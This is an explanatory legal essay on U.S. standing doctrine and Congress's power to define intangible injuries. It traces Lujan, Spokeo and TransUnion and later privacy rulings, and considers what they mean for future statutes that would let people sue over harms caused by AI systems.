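# Congress's power to define intangible injuries, and what it means for lawsuits over AI harms

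## What is standing, and what power over it did Justice Kennedy say Congress has?

In the United States, a person suing in federal court must have standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court derives this requirement from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies" but doesn't define either word.

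Standing is an obstacle for many people whom AI systems have wronged. A tenant-screening program might give a reliable renter a false score that no landlord has seen. A company might make a lifelike digital copy of someone's face without asking, or a chatbot might manipulate a lonely user into hours of conversation that she later regrets. None of these people has a physical injury or a financial loss. Lawyers call such harms intangible injuries, and a federal court may refuse to hear a case about one even if the company broke the law.

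Some lawmakers and scholars hope to change that with statutes that combine a private right of action with statutory damages. A private right of action lets individuals, not only the government, sue over violations. Statutory damages are a sum set by the statute, say $1,000 per violation, that a winning plaintiff receives without proving how much she lost, which suits harms that have no market price. Neither feature by itself gives a plaintiff standing, so the hope rests largely on a sentence Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in 1992 about Congress's power to define injuries. *Article III Standing*, an overview by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warns that two later decisions, *Spokeo* (2016) and *TransUnion* (2021), cast "significant doubt" on Congress's power to create rights that people can enforce in federal court.

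### The three parts of standing

The modern test for standing has three parts. Justice Antonin Scalia set them out for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the same case in which Kennedy wrote his sentence.

The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, which is a concrete harm that affects the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way" and has already happened or is imminent. A job applicant who is rejected because a hiring program wrongly labels him a convicted thief has an injury in fact, but a newspaper reader who is appalled to learn how often the program makes that mistake does not.

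The next requirement is causation. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant, and not the result of an independent choice by someone outside the case. For example, a borrower might sue the developer of a credit-scoring model after a bank turns her down. If the bank's loan officer ignored the score and refused her for other reasons, the developer did not cause her injury.

Finally, it must be likely that winning would help the plaintiff. A singer might ask a court to order a company to delete a model that imitates his voice. If thousands of strangers have already downloaded copies, the order may do little for him. An award of money would at least compensate him for the harm already done.

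The plaintiff has to establish all three parts. General allegations are enough at the start, but by summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the case needs a trial, the plaintiff must produce sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts. Scalia's majority opinion says standing is ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to show when the plaintiff objects to how the government regulates someone else. Someone who sues a regulator for failing to police an AI company therefore has a harder time showing standing than someone who sues the company.

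### Rights that Congress creates

Federal courts did not always require an injury separate from the violation of a legal right. Seidenfeld and Akre, in *Standing in the Wake of Statutes* (2015), recount that a plaintiff once had standing if someone had deprived her of a legal interest. That interest could come from a statute or from the common law, which judges build up case by case. Congress could in effect decide who got into court by creating new grounds for suing. The Supreme Court introduced the injury-in-fact test only in 1970, to let more people sue, especially those whom regulatory statutes were meant to benefit. Soon afterwards, the Court began using the test to turn plaintiffs away.

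The older idea persisted in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973). The mother of a child born outside marriage wanted the father to pay support. Texas made it a crime for parents not to support their children, but its courts applied the law only to the children of married parents. She asked a federal court to forbid the local district attorney from refusing to prosecute on that ground. The justices held, five to four, that she lacked standing because a conviction would put the father in jail, and whether it would ever produce a support payment was speculative. In the footnote, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Congress may create legal rights by statute, and that invading such a right creates standing "even though no injury would exist without the statute". The outcome did not depend on this remark, since the mother was not relying on a right created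 by Congress.

Two years later the Court repeated the principle in *Warth v. Seldin* (1975). It said, in words that *Lujan* quotes, that the injury Article III requires "may exist solely by virtue of" statutes of this kind. But on the next page, in a passage that Seidenfeld and Akre quote, the Court insisted that a plaintiff still allege "a distinct and palpable injury to himself", so lawyers have since been able to cite the case for either side.

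### Why the Court rejected the suit in *Lujan*

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior so that the projects they fund do not put endangered species at risk. In 1978 the government interpreted this duty as covering projects abroad, but in 1986 it limited the duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife and other conservation groups sued the Secretary to restore the earlier rule. The case is named after Manuel Lujan, who was Secretary when it reached the Supreme Court.

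To show injury, the groups relied on two members. Joyce Kelly had traveled to Egypt in 1986 and seen the habitat of the Nile crocodile, and she feared the effects of American involvement in work on the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had gone to Sri Lanka in 1981 hoping to see elephants and leopards, but saw none. She meant to try again, but a development project with American funding now occupied the site. Asked by lawyers when she would go back, she said that there was a civil war going on and that she did not know.

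Scalia accepted that wanting to observe an animal, even purely for pleasure, is an interest that can support standing. The claim failed because "some day" intentions, without a date or a plan, did not make the harm imminent, not because the harm was intangible.

The groups' other argument matters more for Congress's power. It relied on the Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets "any person" sue to stop a violation, including one by a federal agency. The appeals court had reasoned that this provision gave everyone a right to have the consultation take place, so anyone could sue when an agency skipped it, but six justices disagreed.

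Their reason was the separation of powers. Everyone has an interest in officials obeying the law, and in the Court's view Congress and the President are responsible for protecting that common interest. Article II of the Constitution charges the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Scalia reasoned that if Congress could relabel the public's interest as an individual right and let any citizen sue on it, it would be transferring the President's duty to the judges.

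The ruling has limits that bear on AI laws. Scalia kept the principle from *Linda R.S.* but read it narrowly. He wrote that in the examples Marshall had cited, Congress had given legal status to "concrete, *de facto* injuries" that already existed: harm to a resident's interest in living in a racially integrated community, and to a company's interest in selling its product free from competition. He did not decide whether the principle reached further, and said only that the concrete-injury requirement must remain "in suits against the Government, at least". Most people with a complaint about an AI system would sue a private company, and a court that orders a company to pay its victim is not supervising the executive branch, a difference that EPIC emphasizes.

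Scalia also set aside the unusual case in which Congress offers a "cash bounty" to a private plaintiff who wins a suit for the government's benefit. A person who seeks statutory damages, by contrast, is usually suing over a wrong to herself, and Scalia's remark does not settle whether that wrong is concrete enough for standing.

### Kennedy's concurrence

Kennedy joined most of Scalia's opinion and wrote a concurrence, which Justice David Souter joined. Without their votes, only four justices would have supported the ruling on citizen suits, so their understanding of it matters.

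Justices Kennedy and Souter were more open to unusual claims than Justice Scalia was. Kennedy conceded that it might seem trivial to require Kelly and Skilbred to buy airline tickets, though he agreed that their evidence was insufficient. The groups had also argued that anyone with an interest in an endangered species, or a job working with it, could sue over a threat to it anywhere in the world. Scalia dismissed this as "beyond all reason", but Kennedy would not rule out that a similar theory might succeed on different facts.

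Kennedy wrote that as government programs grow more complex, courts must be sensitive to new grounds for suing, even ones that lack "clear analogs" in the common law. Modern lawsuits, he noted, had moved far from early cases such as William Marbury's suit to obtain his commission or Aaron Ogden's suit to stop a rival's steamboats. In his view, Congress "has the power to define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that can give rise to a case or controversy "where none existed before". He did not read Scalia's opinion to suggest otherwise.

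Justice Kennedy attached two conditions to this power. Congress has to name the harm that a statute is meant to remedy, and it has to connect that harm to the people it allows to sue. The Endangered Species Act did neither. Its citizen-suit provision let "any person" sue over a violation of any part of the Act, but Congress had not said what harm a violation does, or why that harm would fall on any person who chose to sue. An AI statute that let any person sue over any violation would have the same defect. A statute would do better if it named a harm, such as the loss of control over one's own likeness, and gave the right to sue to the people whose likenesses a company had copied.

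Meeting the conditions may still not be enough, since Kennedy called them "minimal requirements". He agreed with Scalia that Congress's power has an outer limit, and that courts may not hear citizen suits "in the absence of any showing of concrete injury". The number of people harmed does not matter, which helps plaintiffs when one AI system affects millions, but each plaintiff must show a concrete and personal injury. Kennedy gave practical reasons for this requirement: parties with a real stake argue their cases better, judges decide better when they can see the consequences, and the public can tell who is using the courts and why.

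Kennedy's statement that Congress can define injuries has two possible readings, given that he also required injuries to be concrete. On a strong reading, the statute itself can supply the injury, as the footnote in *Linda R.S.* suggests. On a weaker one, Congress can only recognize harms that people already suffer and that courts had previously declined to remedy. Kennedy's citations do not settle which he meant, because he cited both the page of *Warth* with the strong language and the page of *Lujan* where Scalia construed that language narrowly. Seidenfeld and Akre take the weaker view, that Congress cannot create standing but can influence how judges evaluate interests by recognizing them. This view fits better with Kennedy's insistence on concrete harm, although it somewhat weakens his phrase "where none existed before".

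### Two different powers

Kennedy said Congress can define injuries and articulate chains of causation. The first power lets Congress decide what counts as harm. It might decide, for example, that having a false criminal record in a company's database is a harm in itself. The second power lets Congress identify what links a harm to someone's conduct. It might find that when companies skip bias testing, their hiring programs reject qualified applicants from certain groups more often. A rejected applicant could then cite that finding if the company argued that its failure to test had no connection to her rejection.

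*Linda R.S.* shows why the distinction matters. The mother was clearly injured, because she was receiving no support, but she could not link that injury to the district attorney's refusal to prosecute. No definition of harm could have supplied that link. Justice Byron White, dissenting, found it odd to call the effect of criminal penalties speculative when Texas itself plainly assumed they would make fathers pay. Kennedy would later say that Congress may make that sort of judgment about cause and effect.

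The reasons for trusting Congress also differ between injury and causation. Seidenfeld and Akre argue that whether an intangible harm is grave enough to justify a lawsuit is a value judgment with no objective scale, and that elected representatives have a better claim to make it than judges do. Causation is more a matter of fact, so there they rely on Congress's resources. Congress can call on experts, has staff and money for research, and is not limited to the evidence that two parties present in court. They also cite the legal scholar Neal Devins's caution that Congress may have the means to find facts accurately without much motivation to do so. This caution applies with some force to AI, because a finding about what a system does to people may be out of date soon after Congress makes it.

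### How *Massachusetts v. EPA* used the passage

A concurrence by two justices does not bind lower courts, but fifteen years later five justices of the Supreme Court adopted Kennedy's sentence in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Massachusetts, along with other states, cities and private groups, had challenged the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a majority that included Kennedy and Souter, noted that Congress had authorized this type of challenge. He called that authorization "of critical importance to the standing inquiry" and, in support, quoted Kennedy's sentence, both conditions and the warning about citizen suits.

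Stevens then applied the three-part test for standing. The injury was the state's loss of coastal land it owned to rising seas, which had already risen 10 to 20 centimeters over the twentieth century. Causation required only that the agency's inaction contribute to the loss, and American transportation produced more than 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The remedy was sufficient because regulation would slow warming even if it could not reverse it. Because Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the agency's decision, the state needed to show only some possibility that a ruling would lead the agency to reconsider.

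Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with three others, thought each link too weak. New cars produced only a fraction of 4 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. The computer model behind the forecast of lost land had an average error of about 30 centimeters, while one of the state's experts predicted a sea-level rise of 20 to 70 centimeters by 2100.

The decision supports Kennedy's second power, over causation, more than his first, over injury. Flooded land is a tangible loss, so Massachusetts did not need Congress to define a new injury. It needed help with a long and uncertain causal chain, from car exhaust through the world's atmosphere to one state's beaches, and the majority gave weight to Congress's authorization. But Stevens did not say how much the result depended on the statute. He also held that Massachusetts, as a sovereign state, was entitled to "special solicitude" on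 standing, which a private person suing an AI company cannot claim.

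## How did Spokeo and TransUnion limit that power?

Two cases about false data narrowed Congress's power to define injuries. Both arose under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and other businesses. If a company willfully breaks one of the Act's rules with respect to a consumer, the consumer can sue for actual losses or for $100 to $1,000. A jury may add punitive damages, which punish the company rather than compensate the victim.

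### *Spokeo* and the two guides

The Supreme Court's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016) concerned a website that searches databases for a person's name, phone number or email address and assembles a profile. Thomas Robins's profile described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and plenty of money. He said none of this was true. He was looking for work, and he argued that the profile made him seem overqualified, expensive to hire and less willing to move. He sued Spokeo for failing to follow the Act's procedures for keeping reports accurate.

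The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the suit because Robins alleged a violation of his own rights and had an individual interest in how companies handled his data. The Supreme Court voted six to two to send the case back. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the appeals court had shown only that the injury was personal to Robins, and that the injury also had to be concrete, meaning "real" and not "abstract".

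Alito confirmed that an intangible injury can be concrete and gave courts two guides for recognizing one. The first is history, meaning whether the harm has a close relationship to one that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as a basis for suing. The second is the judgment of Congress, which he called "instructive and important" because Congress is well placed to identify intangible harms. He quoted Kennedy's sentence about defining injuries and articulating chains of causation in support, and Kennedy joined the opinion. Alito did not say what a court should do when Congress recognizes a harm that has no historical parallel.

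In Spokeo, Justice Alito wrote that a plaintiff cannot rely on "a bare procedural violation, divorced from any concrete harm". For example, a company might fail to send a required notice about information that is entirely accurate, leaving nobody worse off. Even false information may be harmless, and Alito doubted that spreading an incorrect zip code could hurt anyone by itself. But he added that breaking a procedural rule is sometimes enough, and that the plaintiff then "need not allege any additional harm beyond the one Congress has identified". His examples included voters who could not obtain information that Congress had decided to make public.

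On the day of the decision, Klein (2016) recalled his earlier worry that a win for Spokeo might stop Congress from giving people private remedies for intangible harms online. The ruling did not go that far. It left the appeals court to decide whether Robins's injury was concrete, and that court found that it was (Solove and Citron, 2021, *Standing and Privacy Harms*).

### The false terrorist alerts in *TransUnion*

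Five years later, the Supreme Court set a firmer limit in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit-reporting companies, sold businesses an add-on that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list.

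TransUnion already knew about the problem. In an earlier case, it had confused a woman named Sandra Cortez with a Sandra Cortes who was 27 years younger. The jury awarded her $50,000 plus punitive damages and wrote a note on the verdict form urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion began requiring names to match exactly and calling people a "potential match", but it still did not compare birth dates.

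In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in California. After a credit check, a salesman told him the dealership would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy it in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy that left out the alert. A separate letter then told him he was a potential match to the list, but did not include the summary of his rights that the Act requires.

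He sued on behalf of all 8,185 people who had received a similar letter over about seven months. The jury's award came to more than $60 million: each person would get statutory damages of $984.22, plus another $6,353.08 to punish the company. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which brought the total to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, five to four, that most of these people had no standing to collect damages.

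### Why 1,853 people had standing and 6,332 did not

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion in TransUnion made history "central" to deciding whether a harm is concrete. In Spokeo, Alito had listed history alongside the judgment of Congress. Under TransUnion, plaintiffs must identify a close historical or common-law analogue for their injury. The analogue need not be "an exact duplicate", but courts may not relax the requirement to suit "contemporary, evolving beliefs" about who should be able to sue. Kavanaugh named three intangible harms that qualify: damage to reputation, disclosure of private information, and intrusion upon seclusion, which means prying into someone's private affairs.

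Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the reports of only 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven months. For these people the analogue was defamation, the old wrong of telling others something false that damages a person's reputation. TransUnion objected that its alerts were misleading but not literally false, because each person was a "potential match". Kavanaugh thought the analogy was close enough, because being labeled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist.

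The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but they had not proved that TransUnion sent it to anyone. Defamation requires publication, which means communicating the statement to a third party. Kavanaugh compared the files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs replied that they had sued over 46 months, not just seven, and that creditors had probably seen many of the other reports. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but said that their lawyers should have produced evidence of it at trial.

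The majority thus applied defamation's falsity element flexibly but its publication element strictly. It gave no rule for deciding which elements a new harm may lack, and lower courts have since disagreed on that question.

A footnote in the TransUnion opinion could matter for automated decisions. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had published the alerts to its own employees and to the firms that printed its letters. The Supreme Court said they had raised this argument too late, and added that publication generally requires evidence that a document was read, not just processed. On a strict reading, a false score that one company's software sends to another's might not count as published until a human sees it. The person scored would still have standing if the score cost her money, for instance by raising the interest rate on her loan.

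### Risk of future harm

The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion had exposed them to a risk, since it might have sent their alerts to a creditor at any time. In *Spokeo*, the Supreme Court had said that a risk of real harm can be concrete. In *TransUnion*, it held that a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can seek an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, but that the risk alone is not enough for damages.

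Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if he hits her, but not if she gets home safely, because the danger has passed and there is nothing to compensate. Under this rule, an AI statute could let someone whose medical records a chatbot might reveal to strangers ask a court to order a fix, but could not let them collect a fixed sum for the risk alone.

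People who suffer because they know about the risk may be an exception. Kavanaugh took "no position" on whether such emotional harm would be enough. The 6,332 could not rely on this exception because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts. He noted that many of them would have learned of their injury only when a check arrived.

He also found the risk too speculative on the evidence. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Justice Clarence Thomas noted that TransUnion had sent potential creditors the alerts for nearly a quarter of the class within seven months. He added that Robins had also sought damages, and that the Court in *Spokeo* had told the appeals court to consider the degree of risk in his case. That instruction is hard to reconcile with a rule that risk supports only an injunction.

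### The badly formatted mailings

The class's two remaining claims concerned the letters. TransUnion had left the alert out of the file it sent each person and the summary of rights out of the separate letter. The majority treated both as formatting errors and held that only Ramirez could sue over them. There was no evidence that any other class member had opened the letters, been confused by them, or would have corrected the file if the letters had been in the correct format.

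The federal government, which was not a party, argued that not receiving required information is itself an injury. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that these plaintiffs had received the information, but in the wrong form, and that the earlier cases about withheld information involved laws that open records to the whole public. In any event, it said, missing information must have some "adverse effects" to count as an injury.

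Thomas objected that the jury had found that TransUnion willfully failed to disclose the information and provide the summaries, and that the majority was treating those failures as mere formatting errors. Still, the holding could limit lawsuits under AI disclosure laws. If a statute required employers to tell applicants when software had screened them, an applicant who never got the notice would probably need to show what she would have done with it, such as correcting a mistake before the employer rejected her.

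### How much deference Congress still receives

In TransUnion, the Supreme Court said that courts must give "due respect" to Congress's decision to prohibit something and let people sue over it. But it also said that Congress may not "simply enact an injury into existence", a phrase Justice Kavanaugh took from an appeals court judge, Jeffrey Sutton. Congress can let people sue over harms that already exist in the real world, but it cannot turn something "not remotely harmful" into an injury.

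These statements are compatible, but together they leave Congress with less power than it seemed to have after *Spokeo*. Alito had called Congress's judgment "instructive and important". Kavanaugh wrote that Congress's views "may be" instructive, and left out "important". He compared the judge's task to deciding whether a law violates freedom of speech, which courts decide for themselves. On the facts, he determined who had standing by comparing their injuries with defamation, and did not cite Congress's judgment as a reason to find anyone harmed.

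Courts still defer to Congress in some ways. Congress can let people sue over a real harm that the common law would have left without a remedy, as it did for people whose alerts were misleading but not literally false. It can also set the amount of damages. Its views may matter most when a harm has an arguable but imperfect historical analogue. The majority described harms with a historical analogue as "chief among" the intangible harms that count, which implies there may be others. It mentioned harms specified in the Constitution, such as restrictions on speech, and cited an earlier case about discriminatory treatment.

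Neither the majority nor the dissenters in *TransUnion* quoted Kennedy's sentence about chains of causation. Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, cited other pages of *Lujan*, including the one where Scalia said Congress may elevate injuries that already exist. He did not mention *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which a majority had adopted Kennedy's words. So *TransUnion* supports the weaker reading of the power to define injuries, under which Congress can only recognize harms that people already suffer.

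The Court did not need to limit Congress's power over causation in *TransUnion*, because the parties disputed whether the 6,332 class members had suffered any harm, not who had caused it. But the case suggests how far that power goes. Congress had required careful procedures because it believed that careless ones lead companies to spread false information. The majority would not accept that general belief in place of proof that TransUnion had sent out a particular person's alert.

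### The dissents

Thomas, a conservative, wrote the main dissent, and the Court's three liberals joined it. He argued that standing should depend on whose right the defendant violated. When the Constitution was written, someone suing over a private right, such as a landowner suing a trespasser, only had to show that the right was violated. Someone suing over a duty owed to the whole community, such as the duty not to overgraze public land, also had to show actual damage.

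Thomas argued that the same was true of rights legislatures created. The first Congress's 1790 copyright law let authors collect statutory damages even if they had lost no money. In an 1813 patent case, Justice Joseph Story wrote that "every violation of a right imports some damage". The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes a company that violates a consumer's rights liable "to that consumer", so Thomas concluded that each of the 8,185 class members had standing. He considered *Lujan* different because the duty to consult about endangered species was owed to the public.

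Kavanaugh replied that this theory would "largely outsource Article III to Congress". Under it, Congress could declare that every American has an individual right to clean air and let each of them collect $100 from any polluter in the country. According to National Review, Thomas did not dispute that his approach had this consequence. But his concurrence in *Spokeo* suggests a partial answer, because he distinguished a duty to protect Robins's own information from a provision that lets all consumers police a company's procedures. A judge who follows Thomas would have to decide which kind of duty a statute creates rather than accept Congress's label.

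Kagan took a more moderate position in a separate dissent, which the other two liberals joined. She accepted that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when a company has broken the law. But she thought Congress is better than courts at judging what causes harm, or a risk of harm, in the real world. She would have let a court override Congress only if Congress could not reasonably have thought that a suit would help to compensate or prevent the harm. Kagan expected this test to give the same result as Thomas's in all but highly unusual cases, which might include a suit over a wrong zip code.

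### Do unharmed plaintiffs take over the executive's role?

Kavanaugh justified the rule mainly by the separation of powers. In his view, the executive branch, which answers to voters, and not private plaintiffs "and their attorneys", should decide which violations of law to pursue and how aggressively. He imagined a woman in Hawaii who sues a factory for polluting land in Maine. She would be suing only to make the company obey the law and to collect money for doing so, not to remedy any harm to herself.

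The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which represents business interests, defends the ruling as rooted in the Constitution's original meaning. Thomas's evidence about early copyright and patent law weighs against that claim. Kavanaugh explained the lack of older cases requiring a concrete injury by saying that before the twentieth century, Congress seldom let people sue unless they had been harmed, but he did not discuss the copyright law of 1790.

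The argument about executive power also fits the facts of *TransUnion* poorly. The woman in Hawaii has no connection to the polluted land, whereas each of the 6,332 had a false alert in a file about them. Thomas had written in *Spokeo* that separation-of-powers concerns are generally absent when one private party sues another over a private right. The argument doesn't explain why the line should fall at publication, either. The 1,853 people who had standing were also enforcing a federal statute without the executive's approval, and their suit interfered with its priorities just as much. They differed from the others because they had a loss to compensate, and that reason comes from Article III rather than from the President's duty to enforce the law.

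The executive-power argument is stronger when a suit's main purpose is to deter violations. Solove and Citron, law professors who specialize in privacy, defend private suits partly as a deterrent. They argue that regulators lack the staff to pursue every violation, so the law in effect deputizes individuals and offers them a "bounty" for enforcing it. That is a good practical reason to let people sue, but the arrangement is almost exactly what Kavanaugh said Congress may not create. Sponsors of an AI bill would be safer emphasizing how it would help people the technology has wronged.

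Solove and Citron are more persuasive about the historical test. The Court never said how close an analogue must be or which period counts as traditional. Two of Kavanaugh's examples, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion, are fairly recent. They grew out of an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, and the first court asked to adopt its proposal refused. Many courts recognized these claims only in the middle of the twentieth century. If judges had applied a strict historical test in 1900, they might have rejected privacy claims that the Court now treats as traditional. Judges who apply one today could likewise reject AI claims that have no close precedent yet.

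They also point out that Congress gave consumers the right to sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in exchange for severe limits on their privacy and defamation claims under state law. *TransUnion* took away part of that right but left the limits in place.

Solove and Citron's argument that the 6,332 class members suffered real harm is less convincing on this record. They observe that people with errors in their files may not bother to apply for loans or jobs, and that anyone would be distressed to be called a potential terrorist. Both harms are plausible, but a person has to know about the error to suffer either one. All 6,332 had asked for their files and been sent letters, so many probably did know. Their lawyers presented no evidence of this at trial, a mistake that a future class could avoid.

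### Rulings since *TransUnion*

No Supreme Court decision from 2024 to 2026 appears to have changed the test. The Court restated it in August 2026 in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation*, an unsigned opinion that let construction of a White House ballroom continue during an appeal. A preservation group had relied on a member who expected to find the building ugly, but the Court said that "mere offense, disagreement, or distaste" is not a concrete injury. The group did not rely on an injury that Congress had defined, so the opinion does not change *TransUnion*'s limits on Congress's power to define injuries.

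## What have courts done with statutory privacy and AI claims since TransUnion?

Federal judges have applied *TransUnion*'s requirement of a historical analogue to hundreds of privacy claims. The overall success rate has fallen only slightly, but results vary much more by statute, and the appeals courts disagree about how close the analogue must be.

### How often plaintiffs show a concrete injury

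In *How Close Is Close Enough*, Hua (2026) compared 579 federal decisions from 2018 to 2024, before and after *TransUnion*. She found 824 opinions and orders through two keyword searches of the legal database Westlaw, and kept those that concerned personal data, included at least one claim under a statute, and had survived any later appeal. She read each one and recorded whether the judge found a concrete injury, along with the statute, the historical analogue and the circuit (the region one federal appeals court covers).

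Judges found a concrete injury in 142 of 224 decisions before *TransUnion* (63.4 percent) and in 202 of 355 afterwards (56.9 percent). The rate fell to 47 percent in 2022, then rose to 56 percent in 2023 and 63 percent in 2024. Hua suggests that judges may at first have read the ruling strictly, and that plaintiffs' lawyers then learned to write better complaints.

The overall fall may be due to chance. It is about 1.6 standard errors (the author's calculation from Hua's totals), and a gap at least this large would occur roughly one time in eight even if *TransUnion* had changed nothing.

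Debt-collection cases account for the whole decline. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, plaintiffs showed a concrete injury in 23 of 32 decisions before *TransUnion* and only 24 of 98 afterwards. Without those cases, the success rate rises from about 62 percent to 69 percent (again the author's own calculation). That rise could also be due to chance, and leaving out the statute with the steepest fall necessarily makes the remaining results look better. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with some commentators' fear in 2021 that the Supreme Court had severely weakened the enforcement of privacy law.

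The study has several weaknesses. Keyword searches miss cases, as Hua acknowledges. She counted a decision as a success even if only some plaintiffs or claims had standing. In some suits, the defendant had moved the case from state court to federal court, and the plaintiff, rather than the defendant, argued that there was no concrete injury. The figures also leave out people who never sued in federal court because their lawyers expected to lose on standing. If *TransUnion* discouraged many such people, the success rate understates its effect.

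### Why some statutes do better than others

The table gives Hua's counts of decisions in which a judge found a concrete injury.

| Statute | Typical complaint | Before *TransUnion* | After *TransUnion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Privacy Protection Act | A company disclosed what someone watched | 1 of 1 | 10 of 10 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Someone stole or exposed personal data | 1 of 2 | 11 of 12 |
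| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Robocalls | 44 of 56 | 33 of 37 |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | An outsider listened in or recorded | 8 of 9 | 22 of 35 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A company mishandled a consumer report | 29 of 62 | 21 of 35 |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | A company took face scans or fingerprints without consent | 13 of 22 | 9 of 17 |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | A debt collector broke the rules on how to treat debtors | 23 of 32 | 24 of 98 |

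Many of these numbers are small, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be an accident. A company violates the video privacy law by telling a third party what a customer has watched. Every valid claim therefore involves a disclosure of private information, which Kavanaugh named as a traditional injury.

The California Consumer Privacy Act imposes many duties on companies, but it lets individuals sue only if someone has stolen, disclosed, or accessed and taken their data. In *Wynne v. Audi of America* (2022), a federal judge relied on that condition in finding a concrete injury. Because of the condition, most people who would lack standing under *TransUnion* have no right to sue under the Act either.

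The debt-collection law regulates conduct, and a collector can break it without disclosing any information. After *TransUnion*, debtors often complained that a collector had given their details to a contractor that printed its letters. Plaintiffs who compared their harm to the disclosure of private facts succeeded in only one of 42 decisions, while those who compared it to intrusion upon seclusion succeeded in 14 of 28. In *Peters v. Lockhart Morris & Montgomery* (2024), a single letter was enough because the collector had mailed it to a woman who preferred email.

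Hua concludes that plaintiffs need to choose the right analogue. That choice matters, but the facts of the case probably matter more. A person who gets an unwanted letter can describe an intrusion more easily than a person whose address went to a printing contractor.

The success rate under the Fair Credit Reporting Act surprisingly rose from 47 to 60 percent, even though both *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* arose under that Act. One possible reason is that lawyers now know they must show that a false report reached someone, and no longer bring claims where it did not.

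### How close must the analogue be?

*Hunstein v. Preferred Collection and Management Services* (2022) was one of the suits over a debt collector's use of a printing contractor. The full Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, compared the plaintiff's alleged injury with the tort of public disclosure of private facts, which requires that the information reach the public or be substantially certain to. The court held that he lacked standing because he had alleged neither, so an essential element of the tort was missing. This approach is known as the element-for-element test.

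Other circuits use a looser kind-of-harm test, under which the new injury need only be the same type as one the old tort addressed. In *Garey v. James S. Farrin, P.C.* (2022), drivers sued under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act after personal-injury lawyers took their names and addresses from accident reports and mailed them advertisements. The Fourth Circuit found standing because the law protects people's right to be let alone. It said judges should consider the type of harm, "not the precise point at which those harms become actionable".

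The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a similar view in *Salazar v. National Basketball Association* (2024). Michael Salazar watched videos on the league's website, where hidden code called a tracking pixel sent a record of what he had watched to Facebook's parent company. The court found this close enough to public disclosure of private facts, even though only one company received the data. A judge who followed *Hunstein* strictly might have ruled the other way, because Facebook's computers are not obviously more "public" than a printing contractor's.

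The choice of test does not always decide the case. *Barclift v. Keystone Credit Services* (2024) also concerned a debt collector's mailing contractor. The Third Circuit declined to follow *Hunstein* and considered the kind of harm instead, but the plaintiff still lost because information that stays inside a contractor's systems does not cause the embarrassment that public exposure does.

The circuits' success rates also don't match the strictness of their tests. After *TransUnion*, the rate rose from 53 to 62 percent in the Eleventh Circuit, which has a strict test, and fell in the Second, Third and Fourth. The mix of cases explains part of this. In the Second Circuit's decisions after *TransUnion*, plaintiffs succeeded in only one of 17 debt-collection cases, but in 14 of the 19 other cases. The Eleventh Circuit is also less strict about the degree of harm than about its elements. It held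 in *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023) that one unwanted text message is a concrete injury.

The disagreement matters for a false score that passes from one company's software to another's without a person reading it. In the Eleventh Circuit, a job applicant with such a score would probably lose for lack of publication. Elsewhere, she could argue that a false score held by an employer threatens her reputation the way a false rumor would, although *Barclift* suggests she would do better if she could show that a person saw the score.

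### Clear violations that gave no standing

After hackers stole data from the credit bureau Equifax, its subsidiary TrustedID ran a website where people could check whether the breach had affected them. The site required them to enter six digits of their Social Security numbers but did not ask for a password or another form of authentication. A South Carolina law forbids companies to require six or more digits for access to a website without also requiring one.

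In *O'Leary v. TrustedID* (2023), the Fourth Circuit held that a user had no standing to sue a company for ignoring a statutory limit, though the judges called the company's doing so "certainly odd." The statute specified exactly what companies must not do and let people sue whether or not a violation had a bad result. But the user had not alleged facts resembling either an intrusion or a public disclosure, so even the court that decided *Garey* found no traditional harm.

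Plaintiffs have similar difficulty showing a concrete injury under laws that require companies to disclose information. Washington State requires employers to include the pay range in job postings. In *Floyd v. Insight Global* (2024), an applicant sued over a posting that left it out. The judge found that withholding information "has no obvious analogue in the history of American courts", and that the legislature wanted to protect applicants from the risk of wasting time on a job that pays too little. The applicant had not shown that he wasted time in this way.

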